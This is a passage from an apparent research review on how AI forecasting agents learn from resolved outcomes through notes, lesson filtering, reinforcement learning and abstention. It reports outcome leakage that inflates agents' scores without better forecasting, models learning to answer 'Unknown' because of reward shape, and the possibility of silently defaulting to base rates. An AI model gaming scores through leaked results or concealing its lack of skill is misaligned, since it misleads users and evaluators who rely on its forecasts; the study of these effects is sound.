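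One entry in the sports note concerns whether a forecast should "collapse toward a recorded outcome", which an agent forecasting a match a week ahead should never need to consider. The entry may come only from the retrospective accounts, and the same note warns against using material from after the cutoff. But Tao and colleagues found that date filters on searches often let outcomes through. If that happened here, advice to trust official results could raise the agent's score without making it better at forecasting.

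### Whether the notes record the agent's limits

Neither of the printed notes marks its subcategory as unpredictable. The format has no field for the agent's past Brier scores in that subcategory or for how they compare with a base rate. The agent must also always give a forecast. In the simulation by Goel and colleagues, agents saw their running skill score every day, but it was a single figure for all questions. A table of scores by subcategory would be easy to add to either system.

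The sports note comes closest to describing a limit, since its default advice is to use market odds. That is sensible because sports markets are hard to beat. But the agent didn't learn it by comparing its record with the market's, because the update procedure doesn't include that comparison.

Only one instruction allows for events that nobody could have predicted. It tells the model to consider that the signal "may be genuinely hard to capture" if the agent also misses the answer when its searches have no date limit. This is a poor test of predictability. If the question is about a coin toss and the result is online, the retrospective agent finds it and answers correctly, so the original miss looks like a gap in the notes. A fair test would compare the forecast with others made before the event.

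GPT-5-mini forecast better on FutureX with notes that Gemini 2.5 Flash had built from its own forecasts than with no notes. (One passage in the paper reverses the two models, but the description of the set-up and the appendix both give this direction.) The studies of metacognition and of Polymarket questions described earlier found that models differ in their strengths, so Gemini's record can't show where GPT-5-mini in particular is weak. The useful part of the notes is therefore probably knowledge about the questions. Chang and colleagues also found that notes from earlier weeks usually helped in later ones, although newer notes were not always better. General advice about a type of question would show the same pattern.

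### What one outcome can teach

Suppose an agent forecasts 80% for a certain kind of event, and beforehand the right figure is equally likely to be 80% or 60%. If the next such event does not happen, the chance that 60% is right rises from 50% to 67%, because a failure is twice as likely at 60% as at 80%. If the event happens, that chance falls to 43%. If 60% is right, it takes about 28 such questions, on average, before the evidence favors it by 19 to 1.

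Subcategories accumulate resolved questions much more slowly than that. The FutureX sample in *ForeDreamer* has 208 questions over about eight weeks, or 26 a week. ForecastCompass had 53 subcategories on FutureX by week 10. At that rate, a typical subcategory would get one resolved question every two weeks and need more than a year to reach 28. Chang and colleagues may have had more questions per week, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

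Requiring a lesson to come up in at least two events gives little protection. If a perfectly calibrated agent says 80% on ten questions, there is a 62% chance that at least two of the events won't happen. The agent can then find two cases of apparent overconfidence even though its forecasts were well calibrated.

Comparing forecasts with hindsight can also make a well-calibrated forecaster look biased. When an event given an 80% chance happens, the retrospective account will tend to be more certain, so the forecast looks underconfident. When the event doesn't happen, the same forecast looks overconfident. Both printed notes list patterns of overconfidence and underconfidence, which this procedure would produce even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Showing a real bias requires counting how often the predicted events happened across many forecasts.

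People make similar mistakes. Fischhoff showed in 1975 that knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable than it was, and Baron and Hershey showed in 1988 that people judge a decision by how it turned out. Writing down a lesson can make the mistake last, because the agent later reads a general rule and may no longer see that it came from a single event.

### How bad luck becomes a rule

Nakayashiki (2026) tested this directly in *Lessons from Luck*. He invented 256 routine tasks, such as sending invoices, each with two tools. In a log of at least 180 runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In the key condition, an agent chose the better tool, which then failed by chance, and a model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model received the full log, the latest result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

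Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. The lesson contained no evidence that wasn't already in the log, yet the new session sometimes followed it over hundreds of recorded runs. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

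Not all of these choices were clear mistakes, because a recent failure could mean that the tool was broken unless the log included a note that failures were independent. The effect was 18 percentage points without that note and 4 points with it. Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect.

Part of the reason may be the wording of the instructions, which Nakayashiki took from an existing memory system called ReasoningBank. After a failure, the model has to work out why the attempt failed and how to prevent that, which assumes there was something to fix. When Nakayashiki added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision by what was known at the time, the rate of bad choices fell to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% with a single neutral instruction, used after both successes and failures, that let the model recommend no change. All the failures in the experiment were pure chance,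 so the results don't rule out that the revised instructions also suppress lessons worth learning.

Choosing a tool is different from forecasting, but a forecaster is in some ways more exposed to the problem. Nakayashiki's models could check the lesson against a long, reliable log, whereas a ForecastCompass agent reads only the lessons, with no count of how often its forecasts came true.

### Testing each lesson before keeping it

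Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Live-Evo*, tried to filter out bad lessons by measuring their effects. Their agent forecasts every question twice, once with advice compiled from up to five stored lessons and once without. If the advice improved the Brier score, the agent raises the weights of those lessons, which makes it more likely to use them again. If the advice made the score worse, the agent lowers the weights. To create new lessons, the agent takes the 30% of forecasts with the worst scores, writes a lesson from each, and forecasts the question again with that lesson. It keeps the lesson if the score improves enough.

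Choosing the worst forecasts selects for bad luck. If a calibrated agent says 80% on 100 questions, about 20 of the events won't happen. Those forecasts will score worst and go into the pool for new lessons, although nothing was wrong with them. Repeating the question doesn't solve this, because the agent writes the lesson after seeing how the forecast scored. A lesson such as "be more skeptical of favorites" will pass this check after any upset, whether or not it is true.

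The weights are a better test because they depend on how lessons perform on other questions. But a lesson can help more often than it hurts and still be harmful overall, like the agent described earlier that usually beat the market but lost to it on average. If a lesson moves forecasts from 60% to 70% when 60% is correct, it would take about 380 uses for the average harm to reach two standard errors, and the whole test on Prophet Arena had 500 questions.

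With GPT-4.1-mini, stored lessons improved the average Brier score on Prophet Arena by 20.8%. Keeping all the weights fixed lost much of that gain, which suggests that the filtering helps. But the improvement was only 3.0% for GPT-4.1, 4.5% for GPT-5-mini and 3.5% for Qwen3-8B. On FutureX, it ranged from 4.4% to −1.3% across four models, and only GPT-4.1-mini got worse. Zhang and colleagues give no error bars, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

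One result does look like gradual learning. On FutureX, forecasts with and without lessons scored equally well on average in weeks 2 to 5, but those with lessons scored better by 0.024 in weeks 6 to 10. That is a short period, and its questions may simply have suited the stored advice.

The paper's worked example shows how a lesson can get credit it doesn't deserve. The agent was asked whether Cincinnati or Pittsburgh would win a football game on October 16, 2025. It gave Cincinnati 35% without lessons and 55% with lessons that warned against relying on betting odds. Cincinnati won, but the result had apparently leaked into the second run, where the search results "confirm the game conclusion" and the agent's reasoning mentions a 33–31 victory. The agent still raised the weights of the lessons, which strengthened its advice to ignore early odds in sports, the opposite of what ForecastCompass's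 sports note recommends.

### When the outcome is a number

An agent can learn more from a numerical outcome than from a yes or no, because the number shows how large an error was and in which direction. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used written memory to improve forecasts of daily ticket sales on a Chinese air route. A statistical model makes a first forecast, and a language-model agent adjusts it for holidays and other events. When the sales figures arrive, the agent stores a note comparing them with the first forecast.

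Liao and colleagues tested the memory on three ordinary weeks in January 2026. After the first week, the agent noted that sales had been 1.025 times the statistical forecast. With this note, its average error in the second week was 176 tickets a day (in rescaled units), slightly worse than the 172 without it. Sales that week were 1.181 times the forecast. In the third week, the error was 60 with both notes and 93 without them.

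These results cover one good week and one slightly bad one on a single route, so they can't show that the method works in general. The useful notes were just two ratios. A program could have multiplied the next forecast by their average without a language model, and Liao and colleagues don't compare the agent with such a rule. The notes helped in the third week because the shortfall persisted. If sales had returned to the level of the statistical forecast, adjusting it based on the same notes would have made it worse.

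The system can also store verbal critiques, but the published prompt for writing them starts from the premise that the agent's adjustment increased the error. As in Nakayashiki's experiment, the model has to explain a failure. It can't conclude that the adjustment was reasonable and the week was unusual. The agent's main instructions then rank multipliers from past reflections above ratios from the same period in earlier years, so a single odd week could override a longer record.

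## Training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts

Reinforcement learning changes the forecasting model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, whereas a correction formula or a set of notes leaves them unchanged. The model answers a forecasting question without seeing the outcome, a scoring rule compares the forecast with the outcome to set a reward, and a training program adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded reasoning more likely. After training, the model can benefit from past outcomes without having a record of them in its prompt.

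A forecaster's own record is usually too short to train on. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public training recipe, uses 1,024 questions, and the studies below use between about 5,000 and 110,000. Repeating questions is a poor substitute for adding more. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found that repetition led to severe overfitting because the model began to learn the outcomes themselves. Developers therefore collect thousands of questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff. They show the model only material from before a chosen date, because if outcomes leaked, training would reward the model for finding them. The model learns from new forecasts on these old questions, not from forecasts it made in use.

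### From an outcome to new weights

Most of the studies use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), or a close variant:

1. The model forecasts the same question several times, with separate reasoning each time.
2. The training program scores each forecast against the outcome. The reward can be the Brier score with a minus sign, so that higher is better.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward. The difference is the forecast's advantage.
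4. The program adjusts the weights so that the text of forecasts with a positive advantage becomes more likely and the text of the others less likely.

Suppose a model makes four forecasts of an event with a true chance of 60%.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average advantage | Average after dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.035 | −0.39 |
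| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.025 | +0.04 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | −0.005 | +0.22 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.055 | +0.13 |

If a model forecasts 90% when 60% was right, and the event happens, training reinforces the 90% forecast. Over many such questions, the larger penalties for confident misses outweigh this effect, so on average training reinforces a forecast of 60% the most.

The last column shows how standard GRPO can cause overconfidence. It also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The penalty for a confident miss is then about as large as the reward for a confident hit, so training favors 80% over the correct 60%. Turtel and colleagues saw this overconfidence in practice. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without it. On one question, the overconfident model's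 reasoning included "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". The other reinforcement-learning studies described below also leave out the division.

### A reward for honesty and correctness

On a yes-or-no question, the Brier score alone rewards honest probabilities. But if the model must also choose an answer, such as the name of a winner, it can get a perfect Brier score by naming one that is certain to be wrong and giving it a 0% chance. If its best answer has a 30% chance of being right, naming that answer and reporting 30% incurs an average penalty of 0.21.

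Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed the loophole by adding a reward for being correct. If C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the model's stated confidence, the reward is

C − (p − C)².

If the answer has a chance q of being correct, the average reward is q − (p − q)² − q(1 − q), which simplifies to the formula given earlier for the FutureSim score:

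q² − (p − q)².

The second term is zero only when p equals q, so the model gets the highest expected reward by stating its real chance of being right. The first term grows with q, so choosing the most likely answer also raises the expected reward. In the example, the model now gets an average of 0.09 for its honest best guess and zero for the deliberate mistake. The logarithmic score has no upper limit on its penalties, so combining it with the same reward for correctness would still favor the deliberate mistake. The honest guess would get −0.31 on average, and the deliberate mistake would get zero.

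The proof shows what the reward encourages, but not how closely a trained model will match it. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. When they rewarded only correct answers, the calibration error was 0.37, so confidence and accuracy differed by 37 percentage points on average. The new reward cut the error to 0.03 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.1% compared with 63.0% when only correct answers were rewarded.

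Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. On six other sets of questions, including mathematics, science and trivia, calibration error averaged 0.40 for the original model, 0.46 after training for correctness alone, and 0.21 with the new reward. The model also became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But an average error of 0.21 is still large, and these questions already had known answers, unlike questions about future events.

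Most of the improvement came from the new reward, not from having the model analyze its uncertainty in writing. Asking the model trained for correctness to do this analysis before stating its confidence cut its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis.

### Results on yes-or-no questions

Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and about 100,000 machine-written ones, using the Brier score as the reward. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the larger Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions that a program wrote from news articles, using the logarithmic score as the reward. In both studies, all the test questions came later than the training questions.

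| Test questions | Brier score before and after | Calibration error before and after | Brier score of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 from Polymarket (14B model) | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 | 0.202 (OpenAI's o1) |
| 500 machine-written (Qwen3-32B) | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.173 → 0.060 | 0.226 (Qwen3-235B) |
| 293 from Metaculus (Qwen3-32B) | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) |

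The trained models beat much larger models that had no forecasting training. The Polymarket result comes from combining seven forecasts per question, which accounts for some of the gain. The market scored 0.151.

A correction formula could have achieved only the part of this improvement that came from better calibration. If all of Qwen3-32B's forecasts on Metaculus questions had been off by the average amount, better calibration would account for about 0.036 of the 0.068 improvement. The same estimate for Polymarket is only about 0.004 of 0.025, so most of the gain there came from better discrimination. Neither study compares training with a formula fitted to the same questions.

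*Future-as-Label* also doesn't report a base rate. If only 20% of its Metaculus questions resolved yes, a constant forecast of 20% would score 0.16 and beat the trained model. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning that most questions resolve no.

Neither study gives results by subject, but the Polymarket study sorts simulated bets by market price. When the price was between 40% and 60%, the trained model's bets succeeded 11.8 percentage points more often than the price implied. When the price was close to 0% or 100%, they did no better than chance. The researchers found this limit by sorting the results afterwards, and the study doesn't show that the model could detect it.

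The better calibration in *Future-as-Label* carried over from machine-written questions to ones that people wrote for Metaculus, although the remaining error was larger on the Metaculus questions. Both sets are yes-or-no questions about the news, so this required fairly little generalization. The study did not test other tasks.

Both studies tested their models on past questions, but Lightning Rod Labs, the company behind them, has also tested similarly trained models on live questions. Its *Prediction Market Forecasting* reports that Foresight-32B scored 0.199 on 251 live Polymarket questions and GPT-5 scored 0.207. Given the spread of scores assumed earlier, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.008. According to the company's *How We Built the Number 1 AI Forecaster*, a successor called Foresight V3 reached first place on Prophet Arena, where every model gets the same background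 material. This is better evidence because the benchmark is independent and live.

In February 2026, Lightning Rod Labs also announced that Foresight-32B ranked first on Prophet Arena's sports questions. The ranking is a live result for one subject, but it doesn't show whether the model can estimate how predictable sport is.

### Open-ended questions from the news

Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by naming an outcome and giving its probability. They published the work as *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* and then, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, as *Curating the Future*. The training set had about 52,000 machine-written questions based on news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

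The reward that Damani and colleagues proposed gave the model little incentive to guess when it was unsure. A model that is 10% sure of its best guess, and says so, gets an average reward of only 0.01, compared with zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. After training on this reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues then added another point for each correct answer, which raises the average reward for the same guess to 0.11 and still makes 10% the best probability to state. With this reward, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time and was more accurate overall. The 40% was therefore a poor measure of how many questions the model could not predict, since it had learned to answer "Unknown" partly because guessing added so little reward.

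This is the only main forecasting study that breaks down results by subject. The table shows the share of correct answers by section of the Guardian newspaper.

| Section | Questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 20 | 21.7% | 33.3% |
| Australia | 15 | 35.6% | 42.2% |
| United States | 21 | 41.3% | 44.4% |
| Sport | 37 | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Football | 30 | 34.4% | 33.3% |

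The model became more accurate on world news but not on sport. The samples are so small that the gain on world news amounts to about two questions, and the researchers had also used this question set to choose their training method. More importantly, the table gives accuracy but not calibration. If the model stayed equally accurate on sport but became less confident where it had been overconfident, it would have learned something about its limits that the table doesn't show.

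Calibration improved on tasks outside forecasting, including factual questions and graduate-level science problems. Forecasting skill transferred less well between question formats. On the study's own score for open-ended questions, where higher is better, training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised the model's score from −0.009 to 0.086, while training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. Training on open-ended questions alone did not improve yes-or-no forecasts.

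Training also had uneven effects on long-range forecasts. Chandak and colleagues checked whether the model's probabilities for related events up to 2028 were consistent with one another. Training made these probabilities somewhat more consistent overall, but the model got worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%.

All the test questions were from May to August 2025, before the study appeared, so it includes no live test.

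### Mantic's larger model

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, a company that enters forecasting tournaments, trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on roughly 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a given date. Before training, other agents researched each question and stored their findings. The model reads these findings and describes several scenarios for when the event might occur. Software then uses the scenarios to calculate the probability that the event happens before the deadline.

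Mantic tested the model on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025, using a logarithmic score that gives 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a correct forecast made with certainty. Training raised the model's average score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general models in the comparison. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes rose from about 65% to 69%. A constant forecast of 18.8%, the base rate from the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3, so the model had considerable skill even before training.

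The training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, so some are later than the test questions. The background material for those later questions could have taught the model about events in the test period, which weakens this result.

Mantic doesn't break the scores down by subject or test whether calibration improved on other tasks. It has done well in live tournaments, but the live results it reports came from systems without this training.

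### What the reward leaves out

In these four forecasting studies, the model receives its background material and learns only how to use it, so the training cannot teach it to find better sources. Yet Tao and colleagues found that missing information was a bigger problem than misread information. The model can learn to be less confident when its material is thin, but it may still lack the fact that would settle the question.

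In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) trained models of up to 14 billion parameters that could look up earlier versions of Wikipedia articles or use news summaries. If the model chooses its own searches, the reward can also encourage better research.

A better score after training doesn't prove that the model learned from outcomes, either. Ye and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate the research and forecasts of a larger model, without using outcomes as a reward. On later questions, its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 42.8%, and it used its research tools more than twice as often. Its score on yes-or-no questions improved from 0.704 to 0.539 on Brier's original scale, where always answering 50% scores 0.5. Despite this improvement, the trained model still scored worse than it would have by answering 50% every time.

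### Hedging without a name for the weakness

An example from Chandak and colleagues shows a model learning to hedge. The question was which country would face a new 25% US tariff by July 30, 2025, and the correct answer was India. The original model answered South Korea with 85% confidence, because an article had mentioned a 25% tariff on Samsung. Partway through training, its answer was still South Korea, but its confidence had fallen to 60%. Later, its answer was China with 30% confidence, and its reasoning included the lack of direct evidence of a July announcement.

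The model never found the right answer, but its penalty fell from 0.72 to 0.09. In its reasoning, the model identified a problem with the evidence on this question, but it did not say that it tends to be overconfident about trade policy, or about questions where an article mentions the right number in a different context. Training may have changed its behavior on a class of such questions, but the model could earn its reward without describing that class.

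A model could therefore become well calibrated on a category and still be unable to report that it has no skill there. If it gives every question in the category roughly the base rate, it is in effect using a reference forecast without telling the user. None of these forecasting studies reports asking the trained model to predict which categories it would do badly on. Developers could look for such categories by checking where training moved the model's probabilities towards the base rate.

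Training also has little influence on rare categories. If a category makes up 2% of the training questions, correcting a 20-percentage-point error on all of them improves the average Brier score by only 0.0008. The model can learn a separate correction for the category only if something in the question or the background material distinguishes it. Otherwise, the model will learn the correction that suits the more common questions.

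Chandak and colleagues removed questions with numeric answers, and the forecasts in *Future-as-Label* reached at most several weeks ahead. A model can't learn from the outcomes in these training sets how well it predicts quantities, or events that are years away.

### When the lesson goes out of date

Training fits a model to the questions and events of one period. Suppose 35% of the training questions resolved yes, but only 20% of the questions it forecasts a year later do. If the evidence in each question is as informative as before, its odds should be a little less than half of those it learned to give, so a forecast of 50% should become 32%. The model will keep forecasting 50% until someone corrects its forecasts or retrains it.

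The training set may also contain too many questions that resolved early. For their Polymarket test, Turtel and colleagues avoided this bias by keeping only questions whose original deadline had passed, but they describe no such rule for the training questions. A model trained on too many early resolutions could overestimate how often events happen before their deadlines.

Refitting a formula takes almost no computation, but the final training run for the 8-billion-parameter model took about 1,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips. A developer also has to decide whether to repeat the training on each new model, because a newer general model without it may eventually do better than an older one with it.

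Training continuously on new outcomes would keep the lessons more current. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a live training environment that rewards forecasting agents according to real outcomes. Questions still take just as long to resolve, so the newest lessons will come mostly from short-horizon ones. Each update also changes the forecaster, so a formula fitted to the old version's errors may correct a bias that training has already removed. The developer therefore has to check the new version on fresh questions before using the formula again.

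## What models do when they may decline

Most of the systems described so far had to forecast every question. In FutureSim, a simulation that Goel and colleagues published in May 2026, an agent could leave a question unanswered for a score of zero, and it saw outcomes as they arrived. FutureSim is therefore the closest available test of whether a forecaster declines to answer when its record is bad.

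### Three months in FutureSim

The simulation runs from December 24, 2025, to March 28, 2026, and all 330 questions are open from the first day. A program wrote the questions from Al Jazeera articles; about half are about international politics or war, and 23% are about sport. On each simulated day, an agent can search the news up to that date and submit or revise forecasts with up to five outcomes each. When a question resolves, the agent sees the answer and its score.

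GPT 5.5, the best agent, got 25% of the questions right. It had given 27% of its wrong final answers a probability of at least 50%.

Three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus, scored below zero in their recommended software, so they would have done better by never forecasting. DeepSeek and GLM answered every question, while Qwen answered only 36.7% of them, or about 121.

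Qwen probably left many questions blank because it stopped working on them, not because it recognized which ones it couldn't predict. It took the fewest actions of any agent, and in early runs Qwen and DeepSeek submitted forecasts on the first day and then only moved on to the next day, until the researchers added instructions to keep updating. Unanswered questions add nothing to the average, so Qwen's whole loss came from the questions it did answer. If it had been skipping the questions it was worst at, it should have looked better when Goel and colleagues compared the agents only on questions that all of them had answered, but the ranking stayed the same, with Qwen last.

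### Starting from another agent's mistakes

Goel and colleagues then started five agents from the same poor forecasts, the first ones Qwen had made. The agents ran in improved software, in which they had finished with scores above zero when they started from their own forecasts. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 by less, and Qwen hardly at all. None had reached zero by the end, even though the daily instructions included each agent's average score so far and stated that a negative score is worse than abstaining.

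An agent didn't need any news to do better than this. By the scoring rule, the average score on a set of resolved questions is

2A − B,

where A is the average probability that the forecasts gave to the actual outcome, and B is the average sum of the squared probabilities. If the agent multiplies all its probabilities by a factor s, the average becomes 2sA − s²B. The best factor is A ÷ B, which gives a score of A² ÷ B. That is above zero as long as the forecasts gave the right answer some probability at least once. Suppose A is 0.15 and B is 0.40. The forecasts then score −0.10, but halving every probability raises this to +0.05. Withdrawing everything is the same as choosing a factor of zero.

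The agents could do this calculation, because their workspace held a file with every question, their current forecast and the answer once known, and they could run code on it. Conditions for recalibration were also close to ideal, because the forecasts still open came from the same model on the same day as those that had resolved. By the end of January, 122 questions had resolved and 208 were open. Goel and colleagues describe no agent that scaled down its remaining forecasts.

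The instructions may partly explain this. They told agents to make a new forecast only if they had specific new evidence about the question, such as news or data, and otherwise to skip it. A poor average score is not that kind of evidence. The instructions also made questions without a forecast the second priority, and gave the score of zero for an unanswered question as a reason to answer it. An agent that followed all of this would leave a bad inherited forecast alone until it found new evidence about that question.

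Withdrawing was also awkward because the agents had no command for it. They would have had to resubmit a named outcome with a probability of zero, a method the instructions don't mention.

An agent could also guarantee a score of zero only by withdrawing everything before the first outcomes arrived, when it had no feedback to learn from. A question's score is final once it resolves, so an agent that learned from January's results and withdrew everything on February 1 would still keep January's losses. If those questions averaged −0.10, it would finish at about −0.04.

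Goel and colleagues favor another explanation, that the agents stayed too close to their initial forecasts. Some of their other results support this. Scores rose fast on the 46 questions where every agent revised its forecast at least once, so the agents could improve a bad forecast when something prompted them to reconsider it, though these were probably also the questions with the clearest news. In another test, GPT 5.5 answered each question separately, one day before it resolved and with no earlier forecast to look at. Its accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 24.8% in the full simulation.

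But the fresh start did not significantly improve GPT 5.5's skill score. The model named the right outcome more often but still distributed its probabilities badly. Anchoring may explain why agents kept wrong answers, but the overconfidence seems to have another cause.

In the experiment, agents built on models from early 2026 did not make a general correction on their own in response to a bad average, though they may have been able to. A rerun with neutral instructions and a command for withdrawing would help settle whether they could.

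### Notes that turn into facts

Goel and colleagues also took away the agents' ability to write and read notes, and all three models they tested did worse. The agents had used their notes to store feedback from resolved questions, evidence from searches and summaries of earlier reasoning. The test removed all of these at once, so it can't show how much the feedback contributed. Notes also helped in a way that didn't depend on knowing outcomes. When a search returned weak or stale articles, agents with notes often kept a sensible earlier estimate, while agents without notes reasoned from scratch and overreacted. Tao and colleagues found the same effect in ForecastGym.

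The notes also did some harm. In runs by several models, agents treated rationales and lessons they had written earlier as established fact, then made overconfident mistakes. Goel and colleagues do not report how many times this happened. A related failure appeared when they stopped adding new articles after the first day. GPT 5.5 kept revising its forecasts and grew more confident without new evidence, until its skill score fell below zero.

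### Learning to turn work down

Forecasts can take months to resolve, but code can be tested right away, so researchers can use programming tasks to watch a model react to failure within minutes. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models nine contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract had to solve a Python task, and gained $1 if it succeeded or lost $1 if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model would therefore average nothing if it accepted every contract or declined every contract, and 50 cents per contract offered if it accepted only the tasks it could solve. The model could see all its earlier contracts and results.

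Across 512 such series, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero.

Sonnet earned more because it became more selective about which tasks it accepted. Its ability to tell the tasks apart did not improve. The human students who became less confident after a calibration report changed in much the same way. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the half of the tasks it feels surer about and 40% of the other half. It earns nothing if it accepts everything, but if it accepts only the surer half, it earns 20 cents per accepted contract, or 10 cents per contract offered. If it declined half the contracts at random, it would still earn nothing.

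After eight contracts, all the models still overestimated how often they would succeed. Their decisions were roughly rational given those expectations, so the problem was their overconfidence. Working on a task didn't reliably improve their estimates either. On longer programming jobs, only four of ten models were significantly better at predicting success after finishing than at the first step, and the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. The newest models in the study were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their reasoning was switched off in the contract test, so current models may do better.

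### Predicting failure before trying

A model can also learn its limits through training. In their 2026 study of capability self-assessment, Yang and colleagues had six open models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters attempt each training problem five times. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. They then trained each model to choose, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger model. They used reinforcement learning to reward choices that matched the results of the five attempts.

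The study's main score runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to decisions to solve a problem and decisions to pass on it. Training raised the models' scores from 0.49–0.74 to 0.75–0.89 in mathematics and from 0.42–0.55 to 0.57–0.69 in science, and the models kept their problem-solving ability. Models trained simply to copy the right choice kept on average only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science, so the limits they had learned no longer applied to them.

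Some of the self-knowledge carried over to new subjects. Before training, two of the models attempted all 722 programming problems. After training on mathematics or science alone, their best scores on these problems rose from 0.36 to 0.64 for one and from 0.41 to 0.63 for the other. One of the two transferred less well from mathematics to science, reaching only 0.51.

The mathematics problems came from three sources, ranging from school arithmetic to competition problems, so a model could do well just by recognizing the source. To test this, Yang and colleagues shuffled the decisions within each source while keeping the number of problems passed on from each the same. This lowered the score by only 3 to 10 points out of 100. The models had learned something about individual problems, but much of their score seems to come from knowing which kinds of problem to pass on. A forecaster would need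 that kind of knowledge to decline whole categories of questions, though its categories would rarely differ so obviously in difficulty.

The models also learned about their own abilities in particular. On the programming problems, their decisions about whether to answer followed their own success rates much more closely than an unrelated model's success rates. Moran and Whiting found almost none of this self-knowledge in 20 models that had not been trained for it, so models may need training to acquire it.

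The training signal for when to decline is weaker in forecasting than in mathematics. Five attempts at a mathematics problem show fairly well whether a model can solve it, but five forecasts of the same event are all scored against one outcome. A model rewarded for declining whenever its Brier score turned out badly would mostly learn to decline questions with probabilities near 50%. A better signal would have to come from comparing the model's forecasts with a reference over many questions in a category.

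### Does training to abstain improve the choice of when to abstain?

Two papers from October 2026 compare ways of making models withhold wrong answers to factual questions. Terven and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B with their scoring rule, which subtracts a penalty for mistakes and gives zero for abstaining. The simplest method states the required confidence in the prompt. A second method, a confidence filter, has the model estimate the chance that its answer is right and withholds the answer if that chance is too low. A third uses a "selector", a copy of the model trained on 8,000 graded answers to make the same judgment. The table averages results at two penalties. The training questions came from TriviaQA, and NQ-Open was new to every method.

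| | TriviaQA: answered (wrong) | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: answered (wrong) | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required confidence in the prompt | 79.4% (42.9%) | −0.141 | 57.1% (74.1%) | −0.279 |
| Filter, raw confidence | 71.0% (35.7%) | −0.075 | 50.7% (70.4%) | −0.229 |
| Filter, recalibrated confidence | 20.2% (23.0%) | +0.024 | 10.7% (63.6%) | −0.031 |
| Trained selector, recalibrated | 30.9% (14.5%) | +0.042 | 9.5% (43.0%) | −0.012 |
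| Always abstain | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Recalibrating the filter turned a loss on TriviaQA into a gain without changing how it ranked the answers. As in the earlier example of category A, recalibration had to come before the decision to decline. The selector then distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, answering more questions with fewer errors.

On NQ-Open, no method did better than declining every question. The selector still ranked answers well, but its correction came from TriviaQA and did not fit the new questions. Strict grading also made the results look somewhat worse than they were. A person reviewed a sample and found that 19 NQ-Open answers marked wrong were right. Correcting them raised the selector's score to −0.004, which is not clearly different from zero.

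Terven and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to teach the model itself when to abstain, but the results were inconclusive and varied between training runs. One difficulty is that a right answer always earns exactly one point more than a wrong one, whatever the penalty. Training subtracts the average reward across a group of attempts at the same question, so if the model answers in every attempt, the penalty cancels out and the model can't learn from them how heavily mistakes are penalized.

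The comparison of abstention methods by Zhang and colleagues suggests that training models to abstain often helps by correcting their answers rather than by improving their choice of what to decline. Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong, and it declines 40, including 30 of those it would have gotten wrong. It makes 10 mistakes in 60 answers, an error rate of 17%. If training also corrects three of those mistakes, the rate falls to 12% even though the model declines the same questions. Zhang and colleagues measured the two effects separately for three models on three sets of factual questions.

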